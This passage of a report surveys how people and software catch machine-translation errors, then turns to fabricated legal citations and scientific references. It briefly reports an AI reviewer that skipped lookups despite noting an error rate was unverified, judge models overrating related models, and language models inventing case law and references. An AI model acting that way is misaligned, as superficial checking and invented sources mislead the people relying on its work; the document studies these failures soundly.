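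Editors also left highlighted errors uncorrected. The uncertainty method highlighted all 13 errors in both languages, but people corrected only 60% of them. One source sentence stated that researchers had found no significant differences, and the altered translation stated that they had found some. Both automatic methods highlighted the altered passage, yet at most half of each group repaired it. A highlight doesn't explain what might be wrong, so an editor can read the highlighted words, find them grammatical and move on without checking the source.

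Many highlights also marked text that people saw no need to change. With human highlights, the post-editors changed 37% of the highlighted characters in Italian and 26% in Dutch. These figures slightly understate the highlights' accuracy, because an editor may change only the ending of a highlighted word. Still, several people found the highlights distracting. Highlights in the translation also work poorly for omissions, because the missing words are not there to mark.

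Results on the planted errors suggest that highlights helped post-editors find errors they would otherwise have missed, although most post-editors said the highlights had not done so. A company should therefore not judge such a tool only by asking its users.

Some reviewers also accept error marks too readily. When Riley and colleagues put false marks among real ones, annotators left an average of 13% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. One annotator left 79% unchanged. A sensible but untested precaution is to hide error marks until the reviewer has traced the translation back to the source.

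### Reviewers who cannot read the translation

Many people who need to judge a translation cannot read it. For example, an emergency physician may write discharge instructions in English for a patient who reads only Chinese. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested two aids with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from real discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether they would give each translation to a patient.

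All 65 physicians first decided without help. Then 30 of them saw the sentences again with an estimate of whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning. The other 35 saw them with Google's back-translation of the Chinese into English. Bilingual physicians had judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate.

The main measure combined accuracy with confidence. A right decision added the physician's confidence divided by 5 to the score, and a wrong one subtracted the same amount, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6, apparently out of 100, with quality estimates, but rose only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation.

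For dangerous errors the order was reversed, as these examples show.

| Subject of the sentence | Risk from the translation | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fainting caused by a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Epilepsy and its drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

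The quality estimates were often wrong. Of the nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk, the software labelled two as fully consistent with the source. A physician who sees only that label cannot find the mistake, whereas a strange back-translation gives them something to question.

Part of the back-translation group's advantage may come from general caution, since a physician who rejects everything also rejects every dangerous translation. The group did worse than the other group on adequate translations. Nearly half the test translations were inadequate, so caution was correct more often than it would be in practice. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 8% of the sentences Google translated into Chinese, and 2% of those it translated into Spanish, posed a risk of clinically significant harm.

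Back-translation can also hide an error by reversing it. Picinini and Ueffing's system translated "the bar", meaning lawyers, as a place to drink. Translated back into English, the mistranslation would probably become "the bar" again. The physicians seemed aware of such limits. They rated their confidence in using back-translation at work 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for quality estimates.

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) later compared four aids in a study of 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish. Each person judged 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance. Half were safe to share, and half needed a bilingual reviewer. Participants decided whether each one was safe to share, first alone and then with one of the aids.

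| Aid | Right decisions with the aid | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Written assessment by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Question-and-answer table | 76.5% | 7.8% |

To make the table, software wrote questions about the English text and answered each one twice, once from the original and once from a back-translation. If the two answers differed, they appeared in another colour. The table did significantly better than the highlights and the written assessment, but not significantly better than plain back-translation. Highlights did not significantly improve accuracy, which is unsurprising when the user cannot read the highlighted words.

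Even with the best aid, nearly one decision in four was wrong, and with most aids people recognised good translations more easily than bad ones. These aids can help someone decide when to call a bilingual reviewer, but they are a poor replacement for one.

### When a full check pays

Checking every segment against its source is worth the time when:

error rate × detection rate × cost of an escaped error > cost of checking

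Suppose a check takes 2 minutes per segment and catches 60% of serious errors, and each missed error takes 600 minutes to fix. The check saves more time than it takes if the serious error rate is above 2 / (0.6 × 600), or 0.56% of segments. If hallucinations occur in 0.1% of segments and are the only errors that matter, each 2-minute check saves an average of 0.36 minutes of fixing time. To justify the check, each missed hallucination would have to take more than 3,333 minutes, or about 56 hours, to fix.

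The figure of 2 minutes may be too high. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports that annotators took a median of 38 seconds per paragraph to mark errors under MQM and 29 seconds under a simpler scheme. At 38 seconds, the threshold falls to 0.18%. But a budget depends on the mean time, which a few difficult paragraphs can push well above the median.

A check also catches more than one type of error, so the benefits add up. In this invented example, no single type would justify a 2-minute check.

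| Error type | Segments affected | Detection rate | Minutes per escaped error | Minutes saved per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detached hallucination | 0.1% | 90% | 600 | 0.54 |
| Changed number or negation | 0.2% | 60% | 600 | 0.72 |
| Small addition | 1% | 40% | 60 | 0.24 |
| Other mistranslation | 3% | 60% | 60 | 1.08 |
| Total | | | | 2.58 |

The total exceeds 2 minutes, so the check is worth doing. Someone who considered only how often hallucinations occur would have wrongly dropped it.

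Triage can make a check worthwhile even for a rare error. Suppose software selects 10% of the segments, and these contain 70% of the hallucinations. The hallucination rate among them is then 0.7%, above the original threshold. In 10,000 segments with 10 hallucinations, reviewers would spend 2,000 minutes on the selected segments and catch about 4. Checking everything would take 20,000 minutes and catch about 6. This example assumes that a detector can select that well, and some hallucinations would remain with either approach.

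Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) found in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* that annotators could save almost 25% of their budget by skipping segments that software rated as likely to be correct. But the annotators were scoring translation systems, and missing an error that would harm a patient may barely change an average score.

The calculation also leaves out the errors that reviewers sometimes introduce. In the experiment with 14 translators, those working into French introduced 113 while comparing the texts. The 2 minutes saved and the 600 lost often belong to different people, and minutes are a poor measure of harm such as an overdose. For medical or legal text, it makes more sense to decide first how many errors can acceptably get through, and then work out how much checking that requires.

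### How long to check

The threshold treats a check as all or nothing, but a reviewer can also check quickly or slowly. *Counting the Bandages*, an October 2026 paper on how much time AI saves, models this choice. It assumes that the chance of finding an error after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. Early minutes are therefore worth more than later ones. If q is the share of drafts with an error, c the cost of an escaped error and r the cost of repairing one found in time, then:

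error rate at which checking starts to pay: q† = κ / (c − r)

best checking time, when q is above q†: t = κ × ln(q / q†)

With κ = 5 minutes, c = 600 and r = 10, checking becomes worthwhile at an error rate of 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft. If better software cuts the error rate to 2%, the best time falls to about 4 minutes. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished documents still contain an error. As long as checking is worthwhile, better software saves time for a reviewer who follows the model but doesn't reduce the number of escaped errors. Making errors easier to find lowers κ, which improves accuracy and reduces the total cost.

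The model can also be used to calculate the loss from misplaced trust. A reviewer who thinks the 10% error rate is only 1% will check for less than a minute instead of 12. About 8.5% of the documents will then still contain an error, and the loss, after subtracting the time saved, is 33.5 minutes per document.

The paper tested an AI reviewer whose instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when more than 4.5% of the drafts were wrong. When the stated error rate was 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of them, and at 10% or more it checked every line in all of them. Average effort rose with the error rate, as the model predicts, but the reviewer hardly ever made the partial check that is optimal under the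 model.

The understated error rate described earlier led the reviewer to spend 21 fewer minutes checking each draft and to let through errors worth 135 minutes. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified but looked nothing up.

The test is weak evidence about people, and it also differs from translation. Whenever the AI reviewer looked up a line showing that a figure was wrong, it corrected the figure, whereas Yamada's students missed the error even with the English sentence about NeXT in front of them. More time helps human reviewers only if they can recognise the mistake when they reach it.

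### Training and workload

Professional experience does not seem to be enough preparation, since post-editors working without highlights in the QE4PE study corrected fewer than half of the planted errors. Ipsen and Dam cite a survey that found Danish translation companies generally gave revisers no formal training. The students in *Source or target first?* corrected only about half of the machine's errors.

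Useful training would probably have reviewers trace real machine output in both directions and then see which errors they missed. The examples should include legitimate explicitations, or reviewers may learn to delete every added word. Training can't replace subject knowledge, since someone who doesn't know a legal term won't recognise a wrong one. None of these studies measured whether training raises the detection rate, so a company should test this by planting errors before and after a course.

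Fatigue may matter as much as skill. Mossop describes an experiment by Künzli in which ten professional translators revised a legal text and two others. Four of them left the legal text worse than the draft. Those who revised it first improved it, while those who revised it last made it worse, and some complained aloud that they were fed up.

More time did not guarantee a better result. The two people who spent longest on the legal text produced the best versions, but the next two slowest produced two of the worst. In the QE4PE study, faster post-editors improved the text at least as much as slower ones. A daily word limit may therefore help less than shorter sessions with other work in between, as Mossop suggests. A company could test this by planting similar errors at the beginning and end of a shift.

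Pay also affects whether reviewers follow the procedure. Two comparisons and a separate check of details take longer than one reading, so a freelancer paid the same rate per word has a good reason to skip steps. If the budget covers only half the work, it is better to choose which segments get the full procedure than to require it for every segment and leave reviewers to decide what to skip.

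## Choosing automatic checks for errors people miss

Software can compare every segment with its source without tiring, but each kind of check detects a different sign of error. Some checks also need access to the translation system's internals, which a customer may not have.

### The system's own confidence

A neural system gives each word it writes a probability. The length-normalised log-probability averages these over the whole translation:

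confidence = (1 / L) × Σ log p(word k | source, words 1 to k − 1)

L is the number of words, and the sum runs over all of them. Dividing by L keeps long sentences from scoring worse just because they are long. A four-word translation whose words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 scores −0.20, while one with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 scores −0.83. The check flags any translation that scores below a chosen threshold. It takes almost no extra computation because the system calculates the probabilities anyway.

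This check misses errors that the system makes confidently. *Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026) describes how a system translating from Sinhala into English can give a fluent sentence a high probability despite getting only a weak signal from the Sinhala, because its model of English is strong. Small additions are also hard to catch. One word with a probability of 0.1 in an otherwise confident 20-word sentence lowers the score only from −0.20 to about −0.31, and a cliché such as "breathtaking" before "view" may be quite probable and so lower it even less.

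### Attention and source contribution

Other checks look inside the network, for example at the attention weights on the source words, for signs that it did not use the source. Guerreiro and colleagues tested a popular check that flags a translation when most of the attention goes to the source's end-of-sentence mark, but nearly all the translations it flagged were correct. Another check, which counts the source words that received little attention, worked much better and was the best at finding omissions.

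Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, explain why attention to the end mark is misleading. The network puts weight there when it relies on its earlier output, which is normal for some words. Their method, ALTI+, estimates how much each source word and each earlier output word contributes to the network's internal values, then combines these estimates across layers. When they provoked hallucinations by inserting a stray token into the output, the source's contribution fell sharply.

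However, as described earlier, Xu and colleagues measured a slightly higher source contribution in hallucinations than in good translations, so a low contribution alone is not a dependable sign of hallucination. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the source contributed much less in ordinary translation from English into Zulu and Xhosa than into French and Spanish, so each language would probably need its own threshold.

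### Comparing the finished texts

Checks that need only the source and the translation can work with any system. One such check uses a model such as LaBSE to convert both sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how similar the lists are. Unrelated sentences score near 0 and close translations near 1. BLASER 2.0-QE, which Tang and colleagues used to find severe hallucinations, predicts similarity of meaning on a scale from 1 to 5. According to *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), several studies found that sentence similarity detects hallucinations better than metrics such as COMET.

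Similarity scores work well for catching a translation about the wrong subject. But a translation that adds "North Korea's" to a sentence about a missile programme keeps nearly all of the original meaning, so its score stays high. Vasileva and Sim found LaBSE similarity inadequate for detecting small additions like this.

They also tested word alignment, which matches words in the translation with words in the source. Their tool flags two or more consecutive words in the translation that have no match. Unlike a similarity score, it can point to the exact phrase, but it misses one-word additions. It also depends on accurate matching, which is harder for languages with little training data.

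Quality estimation models are a more general kind of check, trained on human ratings to predict how good a translation is, given its source. They have done surprisingly badly on hallucinations, even though they should be suitable for errors of every kind.

### Why trained detectors failed in 2022

Guerreiro and colleagues compared the detectors then available on their 3,415 annotated German-English translations. The translation system's own confidence did best among the methods that need no human translation for comparison, and about as well as COMET, which does need one. Simple rules did poorly. Counting repeated phrases raised no false alarms but caught only 32 of 86 oscillatory hallucinations, which repeat words. Searching for identical translations of different sentences flagged 47 outputs, but only 10 of them were hallucinations.

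COMET-QE, a leading quality estimation model at the time, missed almost all the translations that were completely unrelated to their source. Flagging a translation only when both confidence and the COMET-QE score were low, to reduce false alarms, missed nearly 80% of the hallucinations detected using confidence alone.

The likely reason is that quality estimation models train mostly on ordinary translations, which contain few extreme errors. A model can learn from these to score a wrong verb below a clumsy one without learning how to score a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. COMET-QE worked well when Guerreiro and colleagues used it to choose the best of ten alternative translations, a task much closer to its training.

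Training on artificial errors did not solve the problem. Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2021) had replaced some words in good translations and trained a detector to find the replacements. Most of the natural translations the detector flagged were correct. Its training examples differed only slightly from good translations, so it had probably never seen a translation completely unrelated to the source. It may also have learned to treat harmless synonyms as errors. It did best on wrong names and dates, which resemble the replacements it had trained on.

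The comparison covers one small neural system. The annotators judged only translations that at least one detector had picked out, so the results exclude hallucinations that every detector missed.

In a more careful attempt, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke trained a detector on artificial errors, including changed names and numbers, opposites, and swapped subjects and objects. It scored 0.97 at telling faulty sentences from good ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to chance when they shuffled or removed the Sinhala source, so the detector was not just recognising odd English. But the test errors were artificial too. The training labels also counted some acceptable rewordings as errors, such as "stated" for "said", which the researchers expect to cause false alarms in use.

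### Quality estimation in 2025 and 2026

Vasileva and Sim give the most useful recent results. Their company had trained its quality estimation model on about 850,000 sentence pairs, including LLM translations, and then on artificial additions in 13 language pairs. They compared this model with their word-alignment tool and with a rule that flags a segment if either the model or the tool flags it.

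| Test material | Caught by quality estimation | Caught by word alignment | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 outputs from Guerreiro and colleagues' collection | 25% | 61% | 68% |
| 54 additions, refusals and comments in LLM translations from WMT | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 239 additions and detached outputs from in-house LLM tests | 54% | 34% | 75% |
| 22 small additions in English-Italian translations | 18% | 77% | 77% |

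The 2026 model still missed three quarters of the older neural errors. Its miss rate for hallucinations alone may be somewhat lower, because the 380 outputs seem to include other kinds of error. Guerreiro and colleagues counted only 294 hallucinations, and one of the 380 outputs translates a German phrase about a recording made in Brussels as "Brussels". The WMT results probably overstate how well both checks work, because the researchers compared translations that people scored very low with ones that got perfect scores.

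*M²PO* (2025) reports a similar weakness in two other quality estimation models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET. Their performance on a set of natural errors dropped by about 11 points when the test included partial omissions. A metric based on a large language model lost only half a point when the test included partial hallucinations. These results suggest that quality estimation has improved but is still unreliable for partial errors, which human reviewers are most likely to need help with.

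### What the hardest test means for a reviewer

The last row of the table comes from 197 English-Italian segments, of which 22 contained a small addition. The word-alignment tool flagged 76 segments:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an addition | 17 | 5 |
| No addition | 59 | 116 |

Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 17 / 76, or 0.22. Recall, another name for the detection rate, is 17 / 22, or 0.77. All five missed additions were one word long, including "breathtaking" and "bright". The tool could look for single unmatched words, but it would raise too many false alarms.

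Many false alarms came from normal differences between languages. For example, the tool flagged *avranno a disposizione* ("will have at their disposal") because the English had only "get". Only 3 of the 59 were explicitation in the strict sense. Others were hard to judge, such as a translation that added "and hoping" to "keeping our fingers crossed".

A reviewer who spent a minute on each flag would need 76 minutes and would find a real addition about every four and a half minutes. That may be acceptable, but 11% of these segments contained an addition, and ordinary text may contain far fewer additions.

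Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 segments to check in a day and 1% contain an addition. At the same rates, the tool would catch about 8 of the 10 additions and raise about 334 false alarms, so only about 1 flag in 44 would be correct. The reviewer would still save time by checking only the flagged segments, which make up about a third of the text and contain about three quarters of the additions. But after dismissing 40 false alarms in a row, the reviewer may well dismiss a correct flag too.

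The quality estimation model, by contrast, found only 4 of the 22 additions but raised no false alarms. A reviewer could trust its flags but would learn very little when there was no flag.

### Language models as judges

A large language model can also check a translation against its source and report any problems. In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) gave models a source sentence with two translations and asked which one contained a hallucination. They compared these models with an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another and needs much less computing power. The best language model detected hallucinations better than the entailment model in translations from English into French and in both directions between English and German, but not from French into English.

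This is easier than a reviewer's task because one of the two translations was always wrong. The test's definition of hallucination also excluded omissions. For example, translating "it is cold and wet" as "it is cold" does not count as a hallucination, because the translation follows from the source.

Omissions are harder for automatic checks to catch than added or altered facts. Fox and colleagues tested language models as judges of clinical notes drafted from recorded consultations. They made faulty copies of good notes by removing, adding or altering one fact, and measured how often a judge scored the faulty note below the good one, counting a tie as half. Across eight judge designs, the rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts and between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

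Neither rewording the instructions nor asking the same judge eight times produced a usable check. The researchers' explanation is that a judge can look up an added statement in the transcript, but when a statement is missing, the note contains nothing to look up. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one.

| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged |
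|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score out of 10, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps to list facts and check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists the facts and then checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The third method flags a note if any critical fact is missing. Averaging over all the facts worked much worse, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. Even the best method missed most omissions, and it caught only 4 of the 57 omissions where the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note.

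The judges in the first two rows could not use extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, one judge's score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. A model from another company also did better on single notes, so the exact rates depend on the model and its settings. The gap between additions and omissions remained in both cases.

In the equivalent check for translation, the model lists each statement in the source and looks for it in the translation, as a human reviewer can also do. This may work better than it does for clinical notes, because a translation should normally keep everything, while a note can properly leave out much of a conversation.

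### Whether AI checkers miss what people catch

The physicians who edited AI-drafted messages missed omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, so the judges' particular difficulty in catching omissions does not simply mirror a human one. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) found a much wider gap between human and AI reviewers in software projects. Yang, He and Zhou collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised about instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to behave in a project. Three AI review tools, each with access to the whole project, raised only 1.3%, 3.2% and 3.9% of these concerns.

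The tools raised none of the 38 concerns about references to things that had never existed in the project. One tool praised a file for avoiding a supposedly old directory that had never existed. The best tool raised 27 of the 648 concerns about missing content.

These figures don't mean that the tools miss 96% of errors in general, because many of the concerns were judgements about whether a rule was worth having. Yang and colleagues also did not measure how many of the concerns a second human reviewer would have raised. They cite studies of ordinary code review in which individual AI tools found between 20% and 77% of known problems.

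In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess human and AI reviews of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the points a human reviewer had made, and another human reviewer raised 26%. Low overlap with a person is therefore normal and does not by itself show that a reviewer is poor. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human had made, and 82% of those were correct.

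### Whether AI checkers share each other's errors

The same study found that points from two different AI reviewers matched about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Across 71 models, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies.

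A judge model that would make the same mistake as the model it checks marks the wrong answer as correct. In the study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. If a translation model and its checker both misread a phrase such as "turned to NeXT", the checker will approve the error, much as Yamada's students did.

Adding more models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. But a majority vote got only 84.3% right, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer.

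*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

None of these studies tested translation, which can be wrong in many more ways than an answer to a multiple-choice question. Two systems will rarely invent the same sentence detached from the source, but they seem more likely to misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way. A second model is therefore probably better at catching detached sentences than believable mistranslations.

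### Combining checks

If two checks miss errors independently, and each catches a share d of them, then flagging a segment when either check does gives:

combined detection rate = 1 − (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂)

On the 380 older neural outputs, quality estimation caught 25% and word alignment caught 61%. If their misses were independent, the two checks together would catch 71%. They caught 68%, so the misses were close to independent, but quality estimation caught only about a fifth of the outputs that alignment had missed. On the 22 small additions, independent misses would give a combined rate of 81%, but the two checks together caught 77%, the same as alignment alone.

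The best second check is the one that catches the most errors the first one misses, even if other checks are more accurate overall. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, and a company runs two tools on the same text.

| Invented example | Errors caught | Also caught by the reviewer | New errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Tool B | 40 | 15 | 25 |

Tool A looks much better in a product comparison, but Tool B is more useful to this reviewer. The same comparison would show whether a second language model adds anything to the first.

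Accepting a flag from either check also increases false alarms. On Vasileva and Sim's in-house tests, adding word alignment to quality estimation caught about 50 more errors but raised about 315 more false alarms. A second check can instead filter the flags from the first. Suppose a language model filtered the 76 flags on the English-Italian segments, keeping 90% of the real additions and 20% of the false alarms. The reviewer would then see only about 27 flags, 15 of them real, but recall would fall from 77% to 70%.

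A filter helps only if it can detect the error, and COMET-QE missed nearly 80% of hallucinations. Language models are reasonable filters for suspected additions because they are better at checking what is present than at noticing what is missing. Like human reviewers, they would need the surrounding text to judge an addition such as "North Korea's". For omissions, a separate check that starts from the source text is safer.

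The company also has to set each threshold using its own kind of text. Guerreiro and colleagues found that 10,000 clean translations were enough to set one for their detectors. The best method in Fox and colleagues' tests flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10, which worked because nearly all complete notes scored 10. Among real notes from commercial products, only 56% of those with no confirmed error scored 10, so the same rule would have flagged the other 44%.

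## The same problem in legal citations, transcripts and AI research

Reviewers in other fields have also left out checks because people rarely made the mistakes those checks would catch. The table shows what reviewers assumed in three of these fields.

| Work | What review took for granted | Machine error | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings and scientific papers | The cited work exists | A plausible reference to a work that does not exist | Looking up each reference |
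| Speech transcripts | Every sentence corresponds to something a person said | A fluent sentence that nobody spoke | Filters for silence and noise; retraining |
| AI safety research | The researcher would not reveal a test to the system under test | A file name or writing style that gives the test away | Proposals only |

### Fabricated cases in court

Lawyers and judges often argue about whether an earlier case supports a point, but they seldom had to ask whether the case existed, because few lawyers would risk inventing one that an opponent could look up. A language model can produce a realistic case name, court and page number for a case that never happened. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in that case for filing a brief full of cases ChatGPT had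 made up.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A separate British count by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

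Charlotin tracks only decisions in which a court dealt with the problem, so these counts omit fake citations that nobody noticed and don't measure error rates. The database also includes some cases of alleged but unconfirmed AI use.

New cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter when Robert's article appeared on 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, although some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. People do not seem to be using AI less. *From Process to Evidence* cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which text flagged by a detector as AI-generated rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026.

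Courts have responded mainly by telling filers to check their citations. Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule requiring anyone who signs an AI-assisted filing to make sure it contains no fabricated cases. A southern state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

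The check is easy. CourtListener, a free service, can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its records and flag those it cannot find. A person still has to look at the matches, because an invented case name can appear with the volume and page number of a real case.

But requiring a check does not ensure that anyone does it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output, and a lawyer still filed documents containing hallucinations. *From Process to Evidence* says the policy failed because it did not specify how much verification the tool and task required. If the hallucinations were invented cases, it seems simpler to conclude that the lawyer did not check, since looking the cases up would have exposed them whatever the tool's error rate.

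### Legal errors that a lookup misses

The mistakes Hicks lists fall into the same two groups as before, errors present in the text and omissions, and the checks take more work further down the table.

| Error | Present in the text? | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | Yes | A lookup |
| A real case that does not support the point | Yes | Reading the case |
| A real case that a later court overturned | Yes, though the brief looks normal | A citator, which tracks what later courts did with each case |
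| A missing precedent or a dropped argument | No | A lawyer who knows the matter and repeats the research |

AI drafts contain all these kinds of errors. Hicks describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A New York judge has complained that AI-generated filings ignore controlling decisions of the state's Appellate Division. In a 2025 study, legal research tools that retrieve real documents answered 17% to 33% of questions incorrectly or without support, although newer tools may do better.

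*From Process to Evidence* argues that reviewing a draft cannot reveal omissions, even in principle. This is true for a reviewer who has only the draft. In a lawsuit, however, the opponent does separate research and has good reason to point out a precedent that the other side left out. This safeguard works the same way whether a person or a machine missed the precedent. It is much weaker when the opponent has no lawyer, or uses an AI tool that misses the same case.

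### Fabricated references in scientific papers

Peer reviewers usually considered whether authors had cited the right work, not whether the work existed. *GhostCite* (2026) points out that references to non-existent sources are older than generative AI. Researchers have often copied citations from other papers without reading the originals. These human errors mostly came from carelessness. A language model combines author names, venues and technical terms typical of a field, so the references it invents can look like ones a specialist would expect.

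For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The databases lack some real works, so the researchers counted only how far the share of unmatched titles exceeded its level before language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, a preprint server used mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law papers. The researchers estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

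Existing reviews removed few of the fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv passed moderation, which is not designed to audit references. When biology preprints were later published in journals, 85.3% of their fabricated references remained. Most affected papers had only a few fabrications among many real references, so spot checks do not help much. A reviewer who looks up 5 of 50 references has only a 10% chance of finding the one fabricated reference.

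Fabricated references in biomedical papers were still becoming more common in early 2026. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, summarise an audit in *The Lancet* that found that one in 2,828 papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. This rise need not conflict with the later fall in court cases, since scientists often write papers many months before publication. The audit could not establish that AI invented every one of these references.

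Several conferences have had similar problems:

- At three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers. Half were from the most recent one, EMNLP 2025.
- At NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, the AI-detection company GPTZero found 100 fabricated references in 53 of 4,841 accepted papers. Each paper had already passed three to five reviewers, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026).
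- At the main computational linguistics conference of 2026, ACL, the organisers found over 100 affected papers among those they had already accepted.
- At SIGCSE, a computing education conference, verified fabrications rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, as *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports.

Such counts depend heavily on the checker. GPTZero's figure is about 1% of NeurIPS papers, but Russinovich and colleagues found at least two likely fabrications in roughly 5% of papers from NeurIPS and a security conference. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), which cites their result, warns that automatic checkers can give a real but poorly indexed work the same score as an invented one. GPTZero had people confirm each flag, which would have removed many false alarms but could not catch fabrications the software missed.

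### Do reference checkers work?

Conferences have now added a check on references. GPTZero announced that EMNLP 2026 had arranged for the company's software to scan every reference in every submission and for senior members of the programme committee to examine the ones it flagged. Badalova and Mayr's test of five other tools suggests why people need to examine the flags. They tested the tools on 104 references from three documents, and 33 of those references had problems such as a wrong title, mismatched authors or no evidence that the work existed.

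| Tool | Problems caught, of 33 | Good references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but also flagged half of the good references. Fabrications are much rarer in practice than in this test. At the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, 10,000 references would contain 39 fabrications. If RefChecker performed as it did in the test, it would flag about 38 of them, along with about 5,050 real references. The false-alarm rate could be much lower with cleaner input, since some of the errors came from extracting references from PDF files.

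ACL's experience shows that software and people together can find fabrications that peer review missed, though nobody knows how many they overlooked. Organisers disagree about what to do with the papers that contain them. ICLR, another machine learning conference, rejects papers with hallucinated references. The NeurIPS board seemed unsure how to treat those it had already accepted, according to the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026).

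Looking up references may also become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that other papers cite but that cannot be traced to any real publication. Their method accepts a title as real if there is consistent evidence that several papers have cited it, so a fabricated title that is cited often enough could pass. They think authors more often cite a real paper for a claim it does not make, and that this error is harder to detect.

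### Invented sentences in transcripts

A typist may mishear a word or skip one, but is unlikely to write a whole sentence during a silence. The usual measure of transcription quality reflects the more familiar mistakes:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words spoken

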